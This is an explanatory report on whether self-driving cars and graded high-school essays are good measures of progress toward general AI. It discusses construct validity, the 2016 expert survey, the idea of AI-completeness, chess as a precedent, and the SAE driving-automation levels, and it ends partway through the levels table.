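# Self-Driving Cars and Graded Essays as Measures of Progress Toward General AI

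## The two tasks and how they came to be used as milestones

Driving in ordinary traffic and writing a school essay that earns a high grade are two of the tasks people have used to try to gauge progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Many people learn both in their teens, but for most of the field's history no machine could do either. *Reframing the "AI Effect"* quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who recalled in *Wired* in October 2014 that people would once have said "only a superintelligent AI could drive a car". Less than two years later, a survey of machine-learning researchers listed the school essay among 32 things AI might one day do, with a separate question about truck drivers.

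### Benchmarks, milestones and general intelligence

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. For example, a thousand exam questions with an answer key form a benchmark, and each program that takes the exam gets a score. A milestone task is a single task that people treat as a sign of how far AI has come when a machine first achieves it. The result is the date of that first success. For beating the world chess champion, it was 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov. The categories can overlap because anyone can declare a passing score on a benchmark to be a milestone, as happened with the American bar exam.

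The word "milestone" can mean either a step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) or the point of reaching it, and the difference matters for the rest of this report. *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the first meaning, defining milestones as capabilities that "lie on the path from the present day to AGI". Kelly's remark about driving implies the much stronger claim that a machine able to drive would already have reached AGI.

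General intelligence here means the ability to learn and perform a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones that a system was not built for. A narrow skill is competence at one task or a small family of tasks. Deep Blue, for example, played chess at the highest level and did nothing else. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the same distinction about driving in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019). He wrote that a machine with human-level general intelligence ought to be able to drive a car, but that a self-driving car need not have general intelligence.

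How a system acquired a skill also affects whether that skill is evidence of general ability. A teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, whereas the cars of the driverless-taxi company Waymo have logged millions. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* uses this contrast to introduce "sample-efficient learning", the ability to pick up a skill from few examples. The teenager learns to drive through an ability that would have worked equally well for learning cooking or carpentry. It is much less clear that the taxi's driving comes from such an ability.

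Definitions of AGI vary, and some leave out learning altogether. OpenAI's charter, cited in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 2016 survey used a more demanding standard, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), who reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, write that they wanted to capture what people mean by "human-level AI" or "general AI". An earlier survey had required only a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical human. But HLMI is not the same as general intelligence. It is a standard of performance and price, and a very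 large collection of narrow systems would meet it, because the definition doesn't require one machine to do every task.

### Proxies and construct validity

Nobody can observe general intelligence directly, so anyone who wants to track it has to use a proxy, a measurable feature that goes along with the quality of interest but is not that quality. For example, a dinner guest might judge how well-read the host is by counting the books on the shelves. The count is a fair guide among people who buy books to read them, but it is useless if the host bought the books by the metre to furnish the room. The guest cannot tell from the shelves alone why the host bought them.

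Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The "construct" is the unobservable trait being tested, such as being well-read. Cronbach and Meehl formalised the idea for psychology in 1955, and AI researchers have since borrowed it because they also try to measure traits they can't observe directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales because mathematical ability, unlike length, has no definite metric.

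*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank AI models. One score, accuracy on a question set called BBQ, is supposed to measure social bias, but its ranking of models agreed more closely with the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than with those from other bias benchmarks. This suggests that BBQ accuracy may reflect reasoning ability instead. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, which draws on a review by Bean and colleagues, more than half of the benchmarks in that review either used a contested definition of what they measured or did not define it.

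*Measuring what Matters* (2025) distinguishes several parts of construct validity. Face validity is whether a test looks, at first sight, like a fair representation of what it is meant to measure. Content validity is whether the test covers all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure. Driving and essay writing both have a good deal of face validity as signs of intelligence, since each seems to require judgement and knowledge of the world. Their content validity is poor, as it would be for any single task, because general intelligence is by definition the ability to handle many kinds of task.

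A proxy that works for people can also fail when the test-taker is a machine, which may pass without having the ability the test is meant to indicate. *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities* gives two cases. Chess was used as a proxy for thinking because it seemed to require reasoning and was easy to score, but a program mastered it by searching through possible moves and judging positions with rules of thumb. The bar exam was a proxy for the ability to practise law. GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, passed it by drawing on an enormous body of training text, but still lacked the reliable extended reasoning that a lawyer needs.

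The two tasks differ in how useful they are in themselves. A car that carries people safely across town is useful whether or not it shows anything about intelligence. A teacher assigns an essay on whaling to find out what a pupil has understood, and hardly anyone needs the essay itself. The essay is therefore a proxy even when a pupil writes it, and treating a machine's essay as a sign of general intelligence adds a second inference to the teacher's.

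### Driving, writing and marking

The essay milestone concerns writing essays, not marking them. Discussions of AI and school essays often confuse the two tasks, though they have little in common. Writing an essay requires producing several pages of connected argument from a question, while a marking program only has to give finished essays grades that agree closely enough with those of human markers. It can come close to this by measuring features that tend to accompany good writing, without being able to compose a sentence. Programs marked essays this way decades before any program could write a good one, so success at marking is no evidence that machines can write.

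A driver acts continuously in the physical world, among other people whose behaviour nobody controls, and can't go back and revise as an essay writer can. A weak paragraph may lose a student a few marks, while a second's inattention on the road can kill someone. So "can do the task" means something different in each case. One good essay is strong evidence that a system can write good essays, but one uneventful trip shows almost nothing about whether a car can drive, because that depends on how rarely it fails over a very large number of trips.

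### What the 2016 survey asked

The survey ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016. It was aimed at everyone who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the leading venues in machine learning. The team contacted 1,634 researchers, and 352 took part. The full text of the questions is in the *2016 ESPAI questions printout* from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI (ESPAI is short for Expert Survey on Progress in AI).

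The essay was one of 32 tasks in the survey. Each respondent saw four tasks chosen at random, and 42 people answered about the essay. The machine had to write an essay "for a high-school history class" that would "receive high grades and ...". The example question was "How did the whaling industry affect the industrial revolution?" Respondents estimated when the task would be feasible, meaning that "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to.

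Driving appeared in the survey's section on occupations, not among the 32 tasks. In that section, respondents considered four jobs together: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. An occupation counted as fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore any part of a job where being human is an advantage in itself, as it is for a jury member, and to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether it would be adopted.

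| | High-school essay | Truck driver |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | One essay | A whole present-day occupation |
| Quality | High grades, and no plagiarism alarm | Better than human workers |
| Cost | No condition | Cheaper than human workers |
| Human help | No condition | None |
| When the standard is met | When a top lab could build the system within a year | When machines can do the job, even if nobody employs them |

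Truck driving is the harder task on almost every line of the table. Many sixteen-year-olds get high grades in history, so a good pupil can meet the essay standard, whereas the machine driver has to outperform professional drivers. An essay would still count if it cost a million dollars to produce, and the wording doesn't rule out a lab generating twenty essays and having a person hand in the best. The essay standard could even be met before any machine had written such an essay, as long as a well-funded lab was less than a year away from building a machine that could. A truck driver's work also includes checking the vehicle, securing the load and dealing with the people at the depot.

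In its notes on interpreting the results, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) warns that an occupation should be automated later than a narrow task with a similar name. If there were an occupation called "math researcher", it should come after the task that the paper labels "math research". A reader who overlooks this may draw conclusions about the difficulty of the subject when "the '-er' is all-important".

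The paper's abstract lists "writing high-school essays" and "driving a truck" side by side, with forecasts one year apart, as activities in which AI will outperform humans. But the survey question about essays did not require AI to outperform humans, and the other question was about truck drivers, not just driving a truck. A reader who knows only the abstract would reasonably miss these differences. Because the questions differed, the close dates are weak evidence that the researchers thought driving and essay writing were equally hard.

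### Why these tasks appealed

Part of the attraction is that no one needs the tasks explained. Most adults have written school essays and most have driven or been driven, so they have a sense of what doing these tasks well looks like. They lack that sense for a task like sorting a list of numbers longer than any in the training data (another of the 32). Teachers were also grading essays and examiners were deciding who may drive long before AI, so a newspaper can report that a machine has passed and readers will feel they know what happened.

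Both tasks also matter economically, though this is clearer for driving. When Grace (2016) asked the public to suggest survey tasks that March, one of her criteria was a link to large changes in the world, and her example was that "replacing all drivers would viscerally change things". The paper begins by saying that self-driving technology might replace millions of driving jobs over the coming decade. Writing high-school history essays is not an ordinary job, but a machine that can write a good one can probably also draft reports and letters, which take up a large part of many office jobs.

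Grace's other criteria are in tension with Kelly's remark. She wanted tasks close to "narrowish AI projects" because those are easier to think about. A five-kilometre race for two-legged robots suited her purposes, but an interpretive dance-off did not, since it would need a broader mixture of skills. Tasks chosen this way are meant to be milestones that experts can put dates on. They are not meant to show that a machine has general intelligence, which is why Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI separately. The essay was not among the 13 sample tasks in her post. The closest suggestion came from a reader, who proposed university coursework that a panel of professors could not tell from the work of good undergraduates. Another comment, which the final survey did not take up, was that building one system to do several such tasks may take much longer than building a separate system for each,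 so a list of single tasks will miss integration if that is a large part of progress.

The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, dates the essay milestone to 2023, soon after the release of the chatbot ChatGPT. Driverless cars now carry paying passengers, within limits. Few people take either achievement as proof of general intelligence, and it is not obvious why tasks that once looked like good evidence of it came to count for so little when machines could do them.

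One explanation is that the two tasks were always poor evidence of general intelligence, but nobody could see this until a machine succeeded at them. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues similarly that solving a problem reveals how it differed from general intelligence. Scientific American reports a less flattering explanation from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, that people redefine "real intelligence" after each success so that it still belongs only to humans. Machines may also not quite have done the tasks as people first imagined them, since a taxi may be confined to certain streets and an essay may have pleased only one teacher. These explanations can all be partly true, and their relative importance may differ between driving and essays.

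## The argument that these tasks require general intelligence

Kevin Kelly's recollection, that people would once have said only a superintelligent AI could drive a car, rests on an argument that people have also made about chess, translation and poetry. For any such task it goes like this:

1. People use a broad understanding of the world to do the task.
2. No narrower method can do the task well.
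3. So a machine that does the task well has a broad understanding of the world.
4. That understanding will show in other tasks too.

Hardly anyone disputes that people use general intelligence to drive and to write essays. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road expects a child to run after it, and a pupil who writes about whaling and the industrial revolution has to know that machinery needs oil. But this shows little about machines, which often get the same result in a different way. A pocket calculator, for example, does long division with a few circuits, although a child needs years of schooling to learn it. The argument therefore depends on the claim that there is no narrower method. Brooks rejects this claim when he writes that a self-driving car need not have general intelligence.

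The claim that a task requires general intelligence is hard to support because it rules out every narrower method that anyone might invent. At any given time, the evidence for it is that known methods have failed and that people notice themselves using many kinds of knowledge when they do the task. But the failures may only mean that nobody has found the right method yet, and introspection is a poor guide to what is difficult for a machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make computers play checkers like an adult, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

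A lot also depends on what "well" means. A program can produce a bad essay by stringing stock phrases together, without understanding anything. A driver who never made an avoidable mistake might have to understand nearly everything that people do on or near roads. But no human driver meets that standard, so a machine could fall far short of it and still drive better than people do.

In a weaker and more defensible form of the argument, success is evidence of general intelligence but not proof. The less likely a narrow system is to succeed, the stronger the evidence. Suppose an observer gives a new system one chance in ten of being generally intelligent, and is sure that a generally intelligent system would succeed at the task. If a narrow system had one chance in a hundred of succeeding, success should raise the observer's estimate from 10% to about 92%. If a narrow system had one chance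 in two, the estimate should rise only to about 18%. So two people who agree on what general intelligence is can draw very different conclusions from the same success because they disagree about what narrow methods can do.

### The term "AI-complete"

Researchers call tasks that supposedly have no narrow solution "AI-complete". Shapiro's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* applies the term to an area of research when solving its problem is equivalent to "producing a generally intelligent computer program". LessWrong's page on the term credits the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo with coining it, by analogy with "NP-complete" in the theory of computation. Erik Mueller used the term in his 1987 doctoral dissertation, where he wrote that daydreaming was one more AI-complete problem and that anyone who solved one problem in AI could solve all the others. Programmers also used it more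 loosely. The entry *AI-complete* in the 1993 Jargon File, a slang glossary, adds that such a problem is "in other words, just too hard".

The analogy with NP-complete problems implies more than anyone has shown. NP is the class of problems whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly. For example, a computer can quickly check that an exam timetable has no clashes, even though finding such a timetable may be very hard. A problem in this class is NP-complete if a computer can quickly convert every other problem in the class into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them. Mathematicians have proved that such conversions exist for thousands of problems.

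In 2012, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed a formal definition under which a problem is AI-complete if people can solve it and a fast procedure can convert every other AI problem into it. Nobody has found such conversions between the tasks that people call AI-complete. It is hard to see how driving could meet the second condition, since there is no obvious way to turn a question about whaling into a traffic situation. In a comment on kraemahz's LessWrong post *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* (2022), Viliam jokingly suggested converting any ethical question of the form "is X better than Y?" into a barrier that suddenly appears in front of a fast car, with one gate that brings about X and another that brings about Y. Real roads have no such gates, so a car can drive well without being able to answer the question.

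The argument that a task requires general intelligence is stronger for essay writing than for driving, because a teacher can set an essay on any question. A machine that wrote an excellent essay on every possible question would have to know something about nearly everything. But the essay in the 2016 survey was a much smaller task, on the sort of question that many pupils and historians have already answered in print.

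Shapiro gives informal reasons for calling particular areas AI-complete. He argues that people have put, or could put, virtually all human knowledge into language, and that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so "a complete natural language system will also be a complete intelligent system". For robotics, he argues that an intelligent robot must cope with new circumstances, which requires solving problems and learning. His case for vision is conditional on "interpreting" an image having a broad enough meaning.

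Driving combines vision with robotics, and essay writing is a language task, so these reasons are relevant to both even though Shapiro discusses neither. But the condition he attaches to vision is a problem for the driving argument, because a car has to interpret a scene only as far as driving requires. It must distinguish a pedestrian from a lamp post and estimate where the pedestrian will go next, but it doesn't have to detect that the pedestrian has been crying. Shapiro also describes a kind of AI research he calls machine intelligence, whose practitioners will use any technique that accomplishes the task, even one that a generally intelligent being probably wouldn't use. People with this attitude did much of the work on both milestones.

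### A left turn across traffic

A well-known case against automated driving came from economists studying which jobs computers would take over. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, argued that computers substitute for workers in tasks that people can do by following explicit rules, and assist them in non-routine problem-solving and complex communication. Frank Levy and Richard Murnane extended this argument in a 2004 book, *The New Division of Labor*, and in a paper adapted from it. The paper, *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (2005), uses the example of a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic.

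Levy and Murnane saw two obstacles to programming the turn. One was getting the information into a form a computer can use, because the driver is processing sights and sounds from the street and the feel of the brake pedal and steering wheel. The other was finding the rules. They quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell", and compare the driver to a parent who can ride a bicycle but can't explain how to stay upright.

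They counted both deductive and inductive procedures as rules. A deductive rule might check a credit card number against a list of reservations before printing a boarding pass. An inductive rule comes from a statistical model of past cases, as when a lender estimates a borrower's risk of default. They explicitly included neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, as a source of inductive rules. They claimed that neither kind of rule could capture the left turn, at least at the time.

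Levy and Murnane arrange tasks in a chart by how hard they are to program. Their two examples at the difficult end are the truck driver's left turn and "writing a legal brief", which is much like writing an argumentative essay. They had therefore put driving and essay-like writing in the same category, for the same reason, a decade before the 2016 survey.

Levy and Murnane did not claim that driving requires general intelligence, although people sometimes cite their left-turn example as if they had. Another of their examples of a task without known rules is a janitor working out the layout of an unfamiliar room by sight, which a cat can also do. A skill can be hard to put into words because it depends on old and highly specialised parts of the brain, which has little to do with how general the skill is.

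In *The Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2014) call Levy and Murnane's 2004 book by far the best thinking on the subject when it came out, but say that Google's self-driving car project began to overturn its conclusion about driving within a few years. Levy and Murnane had qualified their claim in the 2005 paper, writing that such tasks could not be put into rules "at least today". Machines later became able to learn much more from examples. Karen Levy (2021), a sociologist who studies trucking and not the economist cited above, writes that with machine learning it is "less important than it once was that a task be clearly definable and repeatable". Nobody has put a good driver's knowledge into words, but engineers wrote some rules by hand and trained neural networks on recorded examples to supply many of the others.

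### The long tail of rare situations

A more serious argument concerns the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to determine whether a car is reliable. People who make this argument accept that a narrow system can handle ordinary traffic, including left turns. But people drive a very long way between serious crashes, so to match them a car has to cope with almost everything that happens over such distances. Some of those events may be so strange that only general intelligence could deal with them.

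Concern about this weakness predates self-driving cars. *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (Mallery, 1988) described it in expert systems, programs built from hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules. These systems worked in narrow, stable fields but failed suddenly when a task went beyond what their programmers had anticipated, a problem researchers called brittleness. People compensated by supervising the systems. Mallery notes that doctors never left a medical expert system alone with a patient. A driverless car carries passengers without this kind of supervision.

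Mind Matters' *Self-driving cars hit an unnoticed pothole*, a commentary from a website that argues for human exceptionalism, mentions awkward cases such as parade floats on their way to storage and people pushing a fridge on casters. The post by kraemahz concentrates on situations that involve other people's intentions. Someone might box the car in and force it off the road, stand in front of it to delay it, or pretend to be a road worker to rob it. These cases are harder because the car can avoid a fridge without identifying it, but it can't distinguish a fake road worker from a real one without some understanding of what road workers do and why somebody might impersonate one.

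Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, drew a similar conclusion from his company's difficulties. In a tweet of 3 July 2021, reproduced by the Australian Computer Society (ACS), he wrote that generalised self-driving is hard because "it requires solving a large part of real-world AI". In another tweet, quoted in Fox Business' *Tesla’s Elon Musk on why self-driving cars are not mainstream yet*, he gave as a reason that the road system is designed for "biological neural nets with optical imagers", meaning brains with eyes.

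Musk had a commercial interest in making the problem sound hard, since his company was late in solving it. His reason also applies best to cars like Tesla's, which rely mainly on cameras. A car with a detailed map of its streets and laser sensors that measure distances directly has less to infer from images. Musk also referred only to "a large part" of real-world AI, which is a weaker claim than saying that driving is AI-complete.

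Gizmodo Australia quotes Musk describing the same long tail differently. He says that no fundamental challenges remain for Level 5, the grade of automation at which a car can drive itself anywhere a person could, and that there are only "many small problems". If the rare situations are many separate small problems, as this description implies, engineers can work through the most common ones, and a car can become good enough without any general ability. But if the situations have little in common except that people handle them by thinking, solving them one at a time would never be enough, because there would always be new ones.

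### Why a car may not need to handle everything

Even if some situations on the road require general intelligence, a car does not have to handle all of them to drive as safely as people do. Typical drivers get tired, look at their phones and drive too fast. A machine that avoids these errors can do worse than people in strange situations and still be as safe overall, as long as those situations are rare enough.

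As a hypothetical example, suppose that 2% of human drivers' crashes happen in situations that call for deep reasoning and the other 98% come from ordinary errors. A car without deep reasoning might crash ten times as often as people in the difficult situations but only 30% as often in the ordinary ones. For every 100 crashes that human drivers have, the car would then have about 49 over the same distance (0.3 × 98 + 10 × 2). At these relative rates, it would crash more often than people overall only if the difficult situations accounted for more than about 7% of human crashes.

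The real share is hard to establish, partly because a crash report may not show how much reasoning it would have taken to prevent the crash. Some failures that critics attribute to a lack of general understanding look more basic. Mind Matters mentions the Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in 2018. The car's software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and finally as a bicycle. The car could have avoided her by recognising that something was in the way and braking in time, without any deep reasoning about her intentions.

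A car that can't interpret a scene can also usually slow down, pull over and get remote advice from a person, whereas an essay writer who doesn't understand the question still has to write something. Stopping turns many problems that would otherwise require reasoning into delays. A commenter on kraemahz's post adds that a car needs to make only the kind of decision that people make in a few seconds, which leaves out much of what general intelligence is for.

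These replies have limits. Stopping is dangerous on a motorway and can block an ambulance, and people may learn to exploit a car that always stops. Viliam points out that if a gang blocked the road, a human driver might recognise the attack and keep going, while a driverless car would stay put and be robbed. But people don't always deal well with hostile situations either. Another commenter, quanticle, asks what an ordinary driver would do if someone stood in front of the car to delay it. Remote assistance also weakens the claim that the machine did the task by itself, because the general intelligence may be the remote operator's.

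In a second example from the same discussion, a woman who grew up in Karachi says that drivers there who are waiting at a red light on a quiet road move off when a motorcycle tries to stop beside them, because the rider may be a mugger. A company that runs taxis in one city can learn such customs and program its cars accordingly. It couldn't do this in advance for every city in the world, so a car that had to work everywhere would need to pick up local customs as a visitor does. The argument that driving requires general intelligence is therefore much stronger for a car that can go anywhere than for one confined to streets its makers have studied.

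### From the sonnet to the essay

The argument about writing is older than the one about driving, and it was first based on feeling rather than knowledge. In a 1949 London lecture, *The Mind of Mechanical Man*, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until one could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". The machine would also have to know that it had written the work.

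Jefferson's demand is about how the poem comes to be written, so a machine could produce poems that everyone admired and he could still say that it had felt nothing. This makes the demand unsuitable as a milestone, because observers must be able to see whether a milestone has been reached. The demand also requires consciousness, and a machine might have general intelligence without being conscious.

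The mathematician Alan Turing answered Jefferson in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He argued that if the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. People instead take sensible answers in conversation as evidence that others think, and Turing proposed treating machines the same way.

Turing then imagined an oral examination of a machine that had written a sonnet beginning with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick, Dickens's genial character, would not mind the comparison. The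 machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. He doubted that Jefferson would call such a machine an easy contrivance.

The conversation is much stronger evidence of general intelligence than the sonnet. A machine could have copied the poem or produced it by chance, but answering the examiner's questions requires knowledge of metre, the seasons, Dickens and what people find flattering, and the machine can't predict which of these will come up. The essay task in the 2016 survey didn't include any questions to the machine about what its text meant.

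Later writers mostly dropped the demand for feeling and argued that language requires knowledge of the world. The philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the classic example in 1960, while arguing that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. A boy called John is looking for his toy box and finds it in the pen. Any reader can see that "pen" means a playpen, because toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. No dictionary or grammar contains this fact. Bar-Hillel concluded that a translation program would need a universal encyclopedia, and he thought building one was a fantasy.

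The same reasoning applies with more force to an essay. A translator has the original to follow, but the writer of an essay on whaling has to decide what happened, what caused it and which facts matter. The paragraphs also have to be consistent with each other. A writer who claims that whale oil lit the factories, and later that factories had no lighting before electricity, has made a contradiction without breaking any rule of grammar. It was reasonable to think that only a machine with a broad understanding of the world could avoid such mistakes for several pages.

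Bar-Hillel's example and Shapiro's argument both leave open the possibility that a machine could get its knowledge from text. If people have already written down virtually everything they know, as Shapiro suggests, then a program that learns from enough writing might pick up the relative sizes of toy boxes and playpens without seeing either. Large language models, which now write essays and translate, learned in roughly this way. They suggest that Bar-Hillel was right that translation takes a great deal of knowledge but wrong that nobody could give a machine that knowledge.

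The claim that no narrower method would work has held up better for essays than for driving. Nobody built a machine that wrote good history essays and could do nothing else. But a model can have broad knowledge without general intelligence, which also includes the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks. High-school essays may also be relatively easy for a machine that has learned from text, since so many people have written similar ones.

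### What happened with chess

Chess allows a test of the whole argument, because researchers applied it to chess and the outcome is not in doubt. In a 1958 paper on chess-playing programs, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three of the founders of AI research, called chess the intellectual game par excellence. They wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem "to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

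They had good reason to think so. A game of chess can continue in about 10<sup>120</sup> ways, by an estimate the mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1950, so no computer could ever examine them all. Human masters look at a few promising moves and ignore the rest. It was natural to suppose that a machine would have to do something similar, and that whatever let it pick out the promising moves would be a large part of what makes people intelligent.

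Hofstadter went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He speculated that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. In his view, a program that good would have general intelligence, and if asked for a game, it might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. This passage contains the full argument, including the prediction that the program's general intelligence would show in other tasks.

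IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, could not talk about poetry or anything else. It used special-purpose chips to examine up to about 200 million positions a second, and scored them with a formula that its engineers had built and tuned with the help of grandmasters. Looking several moves further ahead than a person can, with a reasonable way of scoring the result, was enough to win without searching all 10<sup>120</sup> continuations.

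Deep Blue's victory refuted the claim that there was no narrower method, but not the claim about people. Kasparov was thinking when he played, not checking millions of positions a second. Newell, Shaw and Simon knew that fast search was possible in principle, but they underestimated how well it would work on hardware thousands of times faster. Hofstadter had already accepted that chess could be played without deep thinking. After Deep Blue won a game in an earlier match in 1996, he told the *New York Times* that a player can bypass deep thinking in chess, much as an aircraft can fly without flapping its wings.

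The argument may still hold for some tasks even though it failed for chess. Chess has a few fixed rules, both players can see the whole board, and a machine can play millions of practice games without hurting anyone. Driving and writing history essays have none of these advantages, so the shortcut that worked for chess was never available for them. The chess precedent shows that experts can be confident that a task has no shortcut and be wrong. This should lower anyone's confidence in the same claim about driving or writing, but it doesn't show that a shortcut exists for either.

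### Climbing trees and buying skill

A more modest defender of milestones might claim only that a machine that drives has taken a step toward general intelligence, not that it has arrived there. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research since the 1960s, attacked this claim too. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he credited Bar-Hillel with naming the first-step fallacy, the assumption that an early success starts a path that leads all the way to the goal. Dreyfus repeated his brother Stuart's joke that this is like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

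A monkey that climbs a tree does get closer to the moon, but nothing it could learn about trees would get it much further, because the rest of the journey requires a completely different method. Similarly, a better chess program may come closer to human performance at chess without containing anything that will help with the next task. To count driving as a step toward general AI, we need some reason to think that the methods that produced it will also work on other tasks.

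Dreyfus's point concerns what we can infer from a success, and it leaves open whether a given success is a step towards the goal. Some first steps do lead to the goal, though it may only be possible to tell which ones afterwards. The Wright brothers' first flight, for example, covered 120 feet and was a real step towards crossing the Atlantic by air. Dreyfus also held that there was no reason to think AI was possible at all, a much stronger claim that the fallacy does not support.

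François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, explained more precisely why skill at a task can fail to show general ability. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what was built into it and how much experience it has had. Two systems with the same skill can therefore differ greatly in intelligence, as the contrast between the teenage learner and the driverless taxi suggests.

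Chollet argued that developers can "buy" any level of skill at a fixed task by supplying enough training data or building in enough of their own knowledge. Deep Blue's makers relied largely on built-in knowledge and fast search, and the makers of driverless cars rely on maps, hand-written rules and millions of miles of recorded driving. The skill of such systems may therefore mostly reflect the intelligence of their engineers.

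This explains why skill at a task can be a good sign of intelligence in people but may not be in machines. People start with similar mental equipment and have limited time, so someone who plays chess well is probably good at learning other things too. Chollet concludes that for machines there is "no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless the task is itself to learn a wide range of new tasks.

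The conclusion is probably too strong if "demonstrates" only means "is evidence for". As situations become more varied, developers have to anticipate more of them or collect more examples. At some point a general ability to learn may be the easiest way to succeed, and a machine's success would then be some evidence that it has one. Chollet allows for something like this when he gives a Level 5 car as an example of broad generalisation, the ability to handle situations that a system's makers did not foresee within a wide category of related tasks. He places this below human generality but well above the ability to cope with small variations on familiar cases. This argument from variety does not apply to a car that works only on selected streets, because its makers can prepare it for one city at a time.

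### Moved goalposts or a fair correction

Once a machine can do a task, people tend to stop counting it as a sign of intelligence, a tendency known as the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, called it an odd paradox. According to a saying usually attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Shapiro writes that, as a result, AI "is left with only its failures". He gives the example of SAINT, a program by James Slagle that could solve calculus problems at the level of first-year university students. SAINT counted as AI when it was new, but many people did not regard the much more powerful programs sold later as AI.

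Critics who complain of moving the goalposts say that people stop counting a task as evidence of intelligence once a machine masters it, to avoid admitting that machines have become more intelligent. Hardly anyone revises their view in the other direction and decides that a task was better evidence of intelligence than they had thought. If each task stops counting as soon as a machine succeeds at it, no series of successes could persuade anyone, and the claim that machines are not intelligent cannot be tested.

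People also seem to judge whether a technique is intelligent partly by how familiar it is, when they should judge by evidence. Mallery observed in 1988 that a new AI technique starts with a "practically mystical aura" and becomes an ordinary tool once wider use demystifies it. Turing had similarly written in a 1948 report that whether people regard a thing as intelligent depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing. But knowing how something works is a bad reason to deny that it is intelligent. If neuroscientists one day explained in detail how a person writes an essay, nobody would conclude that the person had not been thinking.

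The defence is that people are usually changing their minds about the task, not about what they mean by intelligence. A doctor who discovers that a blood test often comes back positive in healthy people will stop relying on it without redefining the disease. Likewise, someone who thought a narrow system had a one in a hundred chance of winning at chess learns that the estimate was wrong when they see that Deep Blue is a narrow system. Continuing to treat chess as strong evidence of general intelligence would be a mistake, and Hofstadter was right to say so publicly.

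If the doctor dropped every test just after it came back positive, without checking whether the patients were really healthy, her colleagues would doubt her motives. Someone who decides that a task doesn't require general intelligence just after a machine does it invites the same suspicion, unless they have evidence about that machine, such as a description of how it works or a list of related tasks at which it fails. They are also more convincing if they said beforehand what would change their mind. And they should admit that their earlier claim was mistaken, instead of talking as if everyone had always known that the task was easy.

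By this standard, the correction for chess was fair, since Deep Blue's design was public and it plainly could do nothing else. The case for correcting the driving claim is nearly as good as long as cars depend on prepared streets and enormous amounts of driving data, though it would weaken if a car could drive well in a country its makers had never studied. The correction for essays needs more support because, unlike Deep Blue, the models that write them can do other tasks, including translating, summarising and writing computer programs. Saying that a model only predicts text isn't enough, because that describes how it produces an essay and doesn't settle what else it can do.

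## What counts as a car that drives itself, and what has been achieved

People use "self-driving" for a car that could go anywhere, for one that keeps to certain streets, and for vehicles that do much less. Over thirty years, they have applied it to a minivan that steered itself across the United States with two people aboard, robots that finished a course in the desert, and taxis that carry the public around parts of certain cities. Nobody has yet built a car that can drive wherever a person could.

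### Levels, domains and remote help

The engineering society SAE International grades driving automation from 0 to 5, based on how the system and a person divide the work of driving.

| Level | What the system does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest of the driving |
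| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and take over at any moment |
| 3 | Drives under certain conditions | Sit in the driver's seat and take over on request |
| 4 | Drives under certain conditions, and stops safely if it can't continue | Nothing |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

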